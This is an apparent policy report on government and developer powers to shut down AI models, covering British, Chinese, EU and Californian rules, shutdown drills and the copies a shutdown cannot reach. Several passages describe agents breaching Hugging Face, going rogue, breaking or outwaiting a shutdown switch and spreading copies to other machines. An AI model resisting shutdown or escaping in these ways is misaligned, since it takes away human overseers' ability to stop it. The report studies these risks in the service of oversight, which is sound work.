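The same authority had less influence over the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, but the authority ordered a block anyway. A fine based on worldwide turnover is much less of a threat to a company that has no European customers or bank accounts.

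### The kill switch that British ministers rejected

The British proposals were amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and the digital systems behind them. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted one for the bill's report stage in the House of Commons. According to ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, it would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems they use or deploy, in an AI emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the intended trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Ministers would still have had to write the regulations before anyone could order a shutdown.

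The House of Commons finished with the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) on 16 June 2026, according to the UK Parliament's page for the bill. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then took up the idea in the House of Lords, where a committee examined the bill in early September. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, he calls the powers a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it can compromise critical infrastructure.

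The Cabinet Office, which leads the government's work on AI safety, rejected the proposals on 11 September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the department's statement to the BBC that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thinks a British switch would do little, because he expects superintelligent systems built in the United States to overwhelm Britain whether or not it has one.

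The Cabinet Office is right that a British order can't stop a model being developed or misused abroad. But Clement-Jones was arguing for something narrower. If a runaway agent is using a data centre outside London to attack the water supply, shutting it down would help even if other copies of the agent exist. A block could also protect a British hospital whose own agent had gone wrong. The better objection is that the amendments targeted data centres, and the model officials wanted to stop might not be running in any British one.

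The government was seeking a related power of its own. The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), dated a week before the rejection, includes government amendments on "vendor-related directions". These would let the Secretary of State order a provider of essential goods or services to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's product if its use created a risk to national security. The supplier could be anywhere in the world. The amendments don't mention AI, but a hosted model would probably count as a service.

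Such an order would go to the customer, so it would disconnect a British power company from a model without stopping the model itself. The Secretary of State would have to consult the customer and the supplier if practicable, but could skip consultation and keep the order secret on national security grounds. Regulations would first have to name the organisations that could receive orders. Parliament would normally have to approve these regulations in advance. In urgent cases they could take effect at once, but would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them.

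The vendor amendments are hard to reconcile with the Cabinet Office's argument. Disconnecting from a dangerous model makes a hospital safer even though the model still runs elsewhere, and ministers evidently thought that protection worth having. Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the bill faced a major vote on 24 November.

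In October the government went further and tabled an amendment on AI security incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help establish how such incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations. The opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reads the new clause much more broadly. It argues that if an energy company used an American model, the model's developer could become a "critical supplier" under the bill, and officials could then inspect the developer and require it to test its models.

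Ministers worry that a tougher law would make developers hold back their products. According to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, business secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC on 6 December that Britain might lose access to frontier models. Officials also fear that the UK's AI Security Institute would lose its early access to American models. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

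Smith cites GovAI research finding that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The difference between the UK and the EU fits Reynolds's concern, since the EU regulates more, but it is small, and the figures alone don't show that the AI Act caused it. They also concern the general burden of regulation, and a power that officials used only in a catastrophe might deter developers much less than a duty to submit every model for testing.

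Britain has one broad emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious harm and existing laws might not be enough. The regulations could plausibly include an order to a British data centre or internet provider. Parliament must approve them within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. No government has used this part of the Act, so ministers would have to draft the rules during the crisis.

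For ordinary incidents, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises any organisation using AI agents to make sure it can "pull the plug" quickly if one misbehaves, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

### How China suspends a service

China has no law specifically for stopping a dangerous model, but its regulators can suspend an online service quickly. The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, these services include the main chatbots.

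Registration makes a later shutdown easier because the regulator already knows which company runs each approved service and whom to call. Officials can also stop a service just for being unregistered, without having to show that the model is dangerous.

Under the 2023 measures, officials can order a company that breaks the rules to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Under separate rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, officials who find a significant information-security risk can require a provider to suspend new accounts or other services, without having to show that the provider has broken a rule. Companies' own duties include restricting or cutting off users who do something illegal with the service.

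The CAC has plenty of experience acting against AI products. In June 2025 it announced that a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 of them, including apps and agents. Many such cases involve small services with unlawful functions, such as copying people's faces or voices without consent. Suspending a leading developer's main model would be a much bigger decision when hospitals and factories depend on it.

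The measures also cover foreign services. If a foreign service reaches users in mainland China and breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can tell the relevant organisations, such as network operators, to take technical measures against it. Regulators can also pressure Chinese intermediaries. Nikkei Asia reported in February 2023 that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer the public access to ChatGPT.

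These rules mostly govern what a service shows the public, so they address some AI dangers poorly. The 2023 measures exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. They would not cover an unreleased model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, although officials could turn to China's broader security laws. For example, the Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict communications in a particular area during a major public-security incident if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves.

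China may soon have rules aimed more directly at AI models. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The announcement gives officials no new power yet, but if the standards include a shutdown test, regulators could refuse to register a model that its developer can't shut down.

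### One American model, three cities

Suppose an American developer runs a model only on servers in Virginia. After a faulty update, agents built on the model start changing records they should only read. A bank in Paris loses track of payments, and a hospital in London finds altered drug doses. A trading company in Shanghai, which buys access through an unregistered local reseller, ships goods to the wrong addresses. The developer insists the update is safe and keeps the model running.

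Each of the three can disconnect its own agent without waiting for anyone else. A shutdown order matters for the other customers, who may not have noticed the problem or may not want to stop.

| City | Who could give an order | Who would have to obey | What would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | The French authority, after an evaluation | The bank, or the company that supplied its agent | That agent in France |
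| Paris | The European Commission | The American developer | The model for customers in the EU |
| London | The Secretary of State, if the vendor amendments become law | British hospitals and other essential services named in regulations | Their use of the model |
| Shanghai | The CAC | The reseller, and Chinese network operators | The reseller's service, and most direct access to the model |

The Chinese order would probably work fastest, because everyone who had to obey it would be in China. The Commission's order would cover the most customers, but it would depend on a foreign company's cooperation. It would also take at least ten working days unless officials treated the case as urgent. Sobel's amendment would have made no difference, because no British data centre is running the model.

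If 1,000 organisations use these agents, with 200 in the EU, 60 in Britain and ten in China, fully effective orders in all three places would leave 730 connected. The French, British and Chinese governments may accept this, since the agents damage only the records of the organisations that use them.

That would not be acceptable if the agents attacked outsiders. Suppose a company in Texas loses control of its agent, which starts breaking into hospital computers in all three cities. The hospitals aren't customers of the model, so cutting off European, British and Chinese customers would not protect them. They could block the agent's internet addresses, but it could attack from others. The Cabinet Office's argument is strongest here, because only the Texas company, the developer and its suppliers, or the American authorities could stop the agent at its source.

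Even the US government's quickest tool might not stop the attack. An export-control letter like the one in June would bar foreigners from using the model but let an American company in Texas keep using it. The letter would stop the attack only if the developer switched the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did.

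## Testing and auditing a shutdown mechanism

A government order to stop a model depends on the company's shutdown mechanism working. That mechanism may go unused for years while engineers change the servers, passwords and software around it. Unless the company tests it, a fault may go unnoticed until an emergency.

### What a test has to measure

A useful test records at least how long the shutdown took, what share of running copies stopped, whether the right users lost access, whether dependent services kept operating safely, and how well the model was restored.

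The measured time to stop an agent depends on whether the tester counts from the alarm or from the pause command. At OpenAI, staff have up to 30 minutes to establish that an alarm is false before they must pause an agent. If they use all 30 minutes and the command takes one more, an engineer could truthfully report a time of one minute, although the agent had 31 minutes to act after the alarm. A tester should record both figures.

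The measured share of copies stopped is accurate only if the count of copies is accurate. Suppose the developer's router lists 1,960 copies and all of them stop, but invoices from its cloud providers show that 2,000 were running. The share stopped is 100% by the router's list but 98% by the invoices. The tester therefore needs a count from records that the shutdown command does not use. Continuing to send requests from outside also helps the tester find any copies that still respond.

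Targeting can fail by missing intended accounts or by blocking innocent ones. If an order names 50 accounts that belong to a criminal group, and the developer's filter blocks 45 of them along with 300 innocent ones, the filter has caught 90% of its targets, but 87% of the accounts it blocked are innocent.

To check whether a handover is safe, the tester has to look at what happens in the customers' operations. At the bank in the earlier examples, the tester would check that staff took over the queue of suspicious payments and that no payment was lost or sent twice. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A developer can't test that ability without the bank's participation.

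The tester can easily forget about recovery once the model has stopped, but should time the restart and check that the weights and logs survived. It is also worth checking that the fraudster's account is still blocked, since old keys can start working again after a rebuild.

A shutdown drill needs a pass mark set in advance, such as stopping 99% of the model's copies within ten minutes and all of them within an hour. Otherwise the company can decide after the drill that its result was good enough.

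### From a written plan to a full drill

Companies can rehearse a shutdown in ways that differ greatly in cost and in what they reveal.

| Exercise | What people do | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Write down who decides, who acts and whom to call | Missing authority, missing contacts, contracts that give no right to stop a copy | Whether anyone can follow the plan |
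| Desk exercise | Talk through an invented incident | Slow decisions and disagreements about who is in charge | Whether any command stops anything |
| Partial live drill | Actually stop some accounts, some copies or one region | Time to stop, targeting and recovery for that part | Faults at full scale, or at the sites left out |
| Full live drill | Actually stop every copy, including those at resellers and customers | All five measures, including the handover | Whether the stop would work against an agent that resists |

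A full live drill on a popular model would be disruptive, since it cuts off every hospital and bank that uses the model. Developers could get much of the benefit with less disruption by running a drill just before a release, when no customers depend on the model, though resellers would not yet have copies to shut down. The day a developer retires an old model is probably better. Copies are still spread across resellers and customers, but they have had months to move away, and the developer is going to switch the model off anyway. It would only need to do so with a single command and time how long the shutdown takes.

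Web services have long run partial drills. About 15 years ago, Netflix began switching off its own servers at random to check that its service would survive. A shutdown drill instead checks that the service stops, so the shutdown has to overcome features that keep it running, such as automatic restarts and spare copies in other regions.

No developer or government is known to have run a live shutdown drill on a deployed AI model in 2025 or 2026 and published the results, though companies may have run drills privately. The publicly known exercises are discussions. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack. OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss various scenarios,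 and Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, so it would not reveal a broken shutdown command. The lack of a published drill is harder to justify because many industry insiders told her they expect a major event within six to 12 months.

Real events provide some of the missing evidence. When Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, the shutdown was close to an unplanned full live test. It disabled both models the night the order arrived, so a large developer can evidently stop a hosted model within hours. But Anthropic has not published how many copies stopped or when the last one did.

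OpenAI has tested a different part of the process, detection, against a past attack. According to Axios, the company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built that monitoring after studying the same attack. The result also doesn't show how staff would have responded to the alert, and when they received one on 27 June, they let the test continue.

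### How often to test

Industrial safety engineers have a simple way to estimate how much regular testing helps against hidden failures, which otherwise go unnoticed until the equipment is needed. In an AI shutdown mechanism, a hidden failure might be an expired password or a new group of servers that nobody added to the list.

Let λ be the average number of hidden failures a year, and *T* the time in years between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance that the switch is broken is zero. It then rises steadily, reaching about λ*T* just before the next test. An emergency that comes at a random moment therefore finds the switch broken with an average probability of about

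λ*T* / 2,

which engineers call the average probability of failure on demand. The approximation works when λ*T* is small.

Suppose a switch develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, so λ is 0.1 per year. With yearly tests, the probability that it fails when needed is 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%. With monthly tests, it is about 0.4%. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts industrial safety functions into four levels of reliability, and moving from yearly to monthly tests would raise this switch from the lowest level to the next.

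The formula assumes that a test reveals every fault, but a partial drill misses some. If monthly partial drills can reveal 80% of faults and a yearly full drill reveals the rest, the probability of failure is about 1.3%. If nobody holds a full drill for five years, the probability averages about 5.3% over that period, slightly worse than with one full drill a year and no partial drills. The remaining 20% of faults accumulate undetected, and running the same partial drill more often won't reveal them.

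### Why a second switch may add little

Adding a second switch can make a shutdown more reliable. If two switches fail independently, each at a rate of λ = 0.1 per year, and staff test both once a year (*T* = 1), the probability that both are broken is about (λ*T*)² / 3, or 0.33%, compared with 5% for one switch.

Real switches often fail together. Both may need the same administrator's password or rely on the same list of servers. Engineers call the share of failures that hit both at once β, and the probability that both are broken becomes roughly

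β × λ*T* / 2 + ((1 − β) × λ*T*)² / 3.

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and it soon dominates.

| Testing, with λ = 0.1 | One switch | Two, no shared causes | Two, 10% shared | Two, 50% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 5% | 0.33% | 0.77% | 2.6% |
| Monthly | 0.42% | 0.002% | 0.04% | 0.21% |

If half of all failures affect both switches, adding a second switch cuts the risk by only about half. One switch that staff test monthly is more reliable than two they test yearly, even when the two share only 10% of their failures. A second button on the same control panel gives a developer almost no extra protection, and letting the cloud provider's staff stop the model with their own credentials gives much more.

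Refinery valves wear out slowly, and their manufacturers can estimate failure rates from thousands of similar valves. Nobody has comparable records for AI shutdown mechanisms, which limits the analogy with industry, and a few drills can't replace those records. A switch that failed 22% of the time would still pass 12 drills in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence would take about 300 successful drills in a row.

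Software changes also tend to introduce faults. A developer that updates its servers every day could break its shutdown switch the day after it passes a monthly test. Testing after each major change would catch faults that tests on a fixed schedule miss.

The biggest difference is that the formula assumes emergencies are unrelated to whether the safeguard is working. High pressure in a refinery is no more likely on a day when the valve is stuck, but an agent with access to the developer's internal systems could wait for a day when the switch was broken, or break it first. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could make several safeguards fail at once. Such an agent is a shared cause of failure, so β could be close to 1 however many switches the developer had built.

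An ordinary drill provides little evidence that a shutdown would work against an AI agent that resists it, because nothing in the drill tries to prevent the shutdown. Testers could make the drill harder by asking a separate team to keep some copies of the model running, using only the access that an agent would plausibly have. Any success would show the developer where its switch is weak, but a more capable agent might find a way that the team missed.

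### What happened at Knight Capital

Stock trading is a closer comparison than refineries because trading firms also run fast software that their staff can lose control of. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

Knight had installed new software on its order-routing servers in the preceding days. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still held code that the firm had stopped using years before. The new software reused a setting that had once switched the old code on. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. Knight made about four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

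The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, later explained why several safeguards that might have stopped this did not. Knight's systems had sent 97 automatic emails mentioning an error before trading began, but staff didn't treat them as alerts. The account that filled up with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, so its engineers tried to diagnose the fault while the system kept trading. They then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old code on those servers too.

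That last step was a rollback, one of the milder ways to correct a faulty AI model, and it made things worse because nobody had tested it under those conditions. A partial drill on one of the seven correctly updated servers would have found nothing wrong. A desk exercise might have shown that nobody had instructions to disconnect the system first and investigate later. Losses were running at roughly $10 million a minute, so disconnecting sooner would have saved a great deal of money.

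The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010 and already in force at the time, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic checks that block orders that exceed preset limits or look like errors. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. The SEC found, among other things, that Knight's 2012 certification was defective because it didn't state that the controls complied.

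The SEC went further in 2014 with Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and clearing houses to test their backup arrangements at least once a year, together with the trading firms they most need in an emergency. Their plans must aim to restore critical systems within two hours of a major disruption. A model shutdown would need similar live tests with outside participants for the handover to hospitals and banks. Rehearsing is much easier for exchanges because they can do it on a Saturday, when they are closed, whereas a popular AI model has customers at every hour of the week.

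### California's Risk Containment Protocol

California's proposal resembles the market access rule. Each large developer would have a Risk Containment Protocol with controls at several levels, from narrow restrictions to a full stop. A licensed independent verifier would check that the controls work, and a senior company official would certify the protocol. The state's power to order a shutdown would depend on these controls, since the state can only order a company to use controls it already has.

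The demand for outside checks goes back to September, when the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed officials to examine a kill-switch requirement for frontier models, with the switch's efficacy "verified on an ongoing basis" by an independent organisation. Ongoing verification matters because a single inspection is weak evidence that a switch will still work six months later. If the recommendations become law, regulators will have to decide what "ongoing" means, and the industrial calculations suggest that yearly checks would be too infrequent for software that changes every week.

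The recommendations would require developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency, according to the Lost Coast Outpost. Governments will have to decide what counts as proof, since a developer could offer anything from a slide presentation to a full live drill. A sensible minimum would be frequent partial drills on the live service, plus a full drill before each major release and when each model is retired, with the verifier choosing some of the dates.

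Having controls at several levels helps only if they don't share a weakness. If an account control, a software control and a data-centre control all need the same login, they amount to a single control, even if a verifier ticks off each one. A more useful test would be to ask the developer to stop the model while the main login system is off.

Certification gives a named person a reason to ask awkward questions, because that person may be held responsible for the result. Knight's experience suggests that the wording needs care, since an official who certifies that the company "has processes in place" has promised very little. A better certificate would state the date of the last live drill, the share of model copies that stopped, and how long the last of them took to stop.

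The executive order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures for verifiers. Even if legislators passed the protocol early in the new year, developers would have to wait some months for a licensed organisation to check it.

### Independence and access

Verifiers that depend on developers for work have a reason to be lenient with them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, which can decline to work with them again. Under proposals reported by the Lost Coast Outpost, the state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning verifiers to companies itself.

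Assigning verifiers is probably the stronger remedy, because a verifier who can't be replaced by a more lenient one has less to lose from an unfavorable report. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and three other economists, supports this. Factories there normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. False reports that a factory complied with the limits fell by about 80%, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that assignment alone would be enough. California's proposal includes a surcharge on verifiers' fees, so developers would apparently still pay their verifiers.

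Few organisations have the skills to test AI shutdowns. If California licensed five verifiers and then revoked one's licence, the other four might not have enough staff to take over its work. Regulators could therefore keep a weak verifier because they have no replacement.

Even an independent verifier can't check a shutdown claim without a full list of everywhere the model runs, the records of past drills, and permission to watch a live drill. The developer's permission isn't enough for copies at a reseller or cloud provider, so its contracts with those companies would have to give the verifier a right of entry.

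METR's work with Anthropic suggests what testers can find when a company gives them access. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which now have fixes. The exercise tested whether Anthropic would notice a misbehaving agent, which comes before any decision to stop it. A similar three-week test of the shutdown mechanism could reveal just as much.

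The State of California also asked officials to consider placing verifiers permanently inside developers' offices. Resident verifiers would see routine changes that might break a switch, such as a new data centre that nobody has connected to it. But they would also spend every day with the people they inspect, and might come to share the developer's view of what is good enough. Rotating the verifiers would limit that problem, though some expertise would be lost. Many countries also require rotation in company audits, where the lead partner must usually step down after five to seven years.

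### Checks after a federal order

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to stop their models, but it does not mention drills or any test before an emergency. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to verify compliance "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review", but only after the company had confirmed that it carried out an order.

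The methods differ in how fast they are and how easily they can be fooled. Telemetry, the stream of readings that servers send out automatically, could show within minutes that a model's traffic had fallen to zero. But the readings come from the company's own systems, so a dishonest company or a capable agent could falsify them. An audit of logs and invoices takes days or weeks but is harder to fool, particularly if the auditor also gets records from the cloud providers. On-site inspectors can see which servers are running, though they would have to know which buildings to visit.

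The duty to verify begins only when the company confirms that it has complied, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing. If the company stays silent, the Secretary would have to rely on the general power to investigate and subpoena documents and testimony. In an emergency, the delay could matter more than the fine. A false confirmation might lead officials to stand down while copies of the model were still running.

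The bill also gives companies a mixed incentive to test. A developer that finds a technical defect in its switch has 30 days to repair it without penalty, so a failed drill does not lead to a fine. But a developer that never runs a drill is not fined either, because the 30 days start only when someone discovers the defect.

The Secretary could correct this without a new law. The bill requires the department to issue its rule on shutdown capability every year, and the Secretary could plausibly treat regular drills as part of "maintaining" a capability. The department's shutdown standards could describe how to run the drills, but those standards would be voluntary, so any binding requirement would have to be in the rule. A company might challenge that reading of "maintaining" in court, since Congress could easily have written "test" and did not.

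## Copies of a model that a shutdown order cannot reach

A developer could pass every shutdown drill and still leave copies of its model running, because its shutdown mechanism stops only the copies it controls. Other copies may be on computers run by strangers, thieves, customers or foreign companies. In the worst case, an AI agent has put the copies there itself. Officials can still have some effect in most of these situations, but usually by ordering someone other than the developer to act.

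| Where the copy is | Who could still act | What an order could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from a public site | Download sites, and companies that host the model for others | Fewer new downloads and less hosted use, while private copies keep running |
| Stolen | The police, and any company renting servers to the thief | A full stop, if investigators find the copy in a country that cooperates |
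| Licensed to a customer | The customer and its data centre | Probably a full stop, if the order names the customer |
| Hosted abroad | The host's government or parent company | A full stop if either cooperates, and otherwise only less access at home |
| Spread to other people's machines | The machines' owners, and cloud and internet companies | Removal copy by copy, unless all the copies depend on one hosted model |

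### Weights that anyone can download

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor the model's use, control who has access to it or withdraw it.

A legal recall is usually impossible too. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, leaves no room for later limits on use. About a fifth of the models in that paper come with custom terms or a separate policy that restricts use, so their developers could at least sue a company that violated them. A legislature could ban the use of a model regardless of its licence, but American export law has never gone that far. The Commerce Department's classification for model weights, now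 abolished, exempted published weights from the start, as *The Open Weight Paradox* points out.

Companies that host open-weight models for others are easier to reach with a shutdown order, and they matter because the best models are so large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). If each parameter takes up half a byte, the file is 1.5 terabytes, and holding one copy in memory takes at least 19 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Few organisations own that much hardware, so most would rent access from a host.

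*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the earlier Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights allowed other companies to serve the model. If a government ordered one of those companies to drop the model, its customers would probably lose access within hours, but they could look for another host. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act against misuse.

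Nobody knows how many private copies exist. Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce* reports that Chinese models account for 45–46% of the tokens (fragments of words) that businesses send through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models. That figure excludes companies running the weights on their own servers, whose copies a shutdown order would miss. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds that some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device.

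Lawfare describes a debate in Washington over making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions. They have a reasonable case, since a business may choose an open-weight model precisely because no supplier can change it or take it away. A hospital running its own copy, for example, could keep using it during a shutdown that disabled hosted models.

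### Taking a model off a download site

A site such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page in minutes, and new users then have to find the weights elsewhere. Some companies' servers fetch the weights from the site each time they start, and would fail at the next restart. The deletion does not affect copies people have already saved.

In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights and put them back on Hugging Face. Few recalls will have better conditions, since Microsoft noticed its mistake quickly and nobody had planned to spread the model.

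A download site can look for exact copies of a model by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and people constantly publish altered versions of popular models for legitimate reasons. A site in another country may also refuse to cooperate. According to Open Source For You, US officials acknowledge that they can't realistically remove models that people have already downloaded and are running themselves.

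Officials therefore have their best chance to withdraw a model before its weights are released. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and released the weights on 4 November. For about a week and a half, the model ran only on servers that Moonshot controlled or had chosen, and the company or the Chinese government could still have withdrawn it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends widening access to advanced models in tiers, which would lengthen that interval and give outside testers time to find problems.

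Moonshot also tried to make the model less dangerous first. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Much of that ability evidently remained. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that the two models did about equally well at attacking three simulated networks. Mythos 5 is one of the two models the US government took offline in June.

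### How far open models trail closed ones

The best estimate of the overall gap between open-weight and closed models is about three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out, but the gap widens by a day each day until a better open model appears. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real gap is larger.

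The gap seems to be wider for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that led open-weight models in October on an index from the research group Epoch AI. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

The measured gap between open models and the frontier depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. If so, estimates that rely on public tests understate the gap.

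A model several months behind the frontier can still do serious damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users, and the model worked out how to attack six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In AISI's July tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

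### Weights that expire or need a licence

Some researchers want to publish weights in a form that the developer can still control. The simplest version would be a program that checks the date and does not load the model after a deadline. The computer's owner could delete the check or set the clock back, so a serious scheme has to build the restriction into the weights or the hardware.

*LoREnc* (2026) describes a lock built into the model's weights. The developer leaves a small but essential part of the model out of the public file, and only users with a valid key can restore it. Without the key, the model's output is useless. The researchers tried to repair a locked image generator by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples), but even 100,000 examples left it far below its original quality.

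That is a good result against someone who has never had the key, though an attacker with more data and computing power might do better. The researchers did not report the same attack on a language model. A worse problem for a kill switch is that a user who has once unlocked the model can save the complete version or pass on the key, and the developer cannot take either back. *Locket* (2025) avoids secret keys for this reason. It attaches small add-ons that make the model refuse certain requests. This could work on a server the developer controls, but a person running the model at home could detach the add-ons.

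*Taylor Unswift* (2024) proposes releasing a mathematically transformed version of the weights that runs much more slowly, so large-scale abuse would take far more computing time. The slower version never expires, and it would not stop someone who needed the model to write only one working attack and could wait for it.

Hardware offers a stronger lock. Anthropic has published design principles for "confidential inference", in which protected hardware keeps a model's weights secret while the model runs. A developer could use this to make a model expire, by encrypting the weights and giving the hardware a key that, like a chip licence, must be renewed regularly. However, Jang warns in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them, and notes that Google's AI chips did not yet support the technique in April 2026.

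This design suits copies on a customer's premises or a foreign partner's servers, but it is a poor fit for open-weight models because people download those to inspect and alter them. A forum post titled *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes that chips enforce safety rules on every model. A chip that blocked a list of forbidden models would run into the fingerprint problem. A chip that ran only approved models would be harder to get around, but every small research experiment would need approval.

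Attempts to make a model's safeguards survive modification have mostly failed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B using less than $200 worth of computing. Researchers have since tried to build models that resist modification, but fewer than 100 training examples can undo these protections, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

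The most promising exception keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. The resulting models still knew little about the subject after 10,000 steps of further training intended to teach it. But they could use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering limits the harm a copy can do even when nobody can switch it off.

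### Stolen and licensed copies

A leak can make a restricted model openly available. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but copies kept circulating, and a government order to Meta would not have stopped them.

Officials have a better chance of shutting down a stolen model if the thief keeps the weights private. There may be only one copy, and a frontier model needs so much hardware that the thief probably has to rent it. Investigators could ask cloud companies which new customers were using enough chips to run a model of that size, then get a warrant for the servers. This would not work against a foreign intelligence agency with its own data centre.

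If open-weight models catch up within about six months, a stolen model that the thief can't improve will by then be no better than one anybody can download. A shutdown order can't shorten the thief's lead, so for these models good security is more useful than any power to switch them off.

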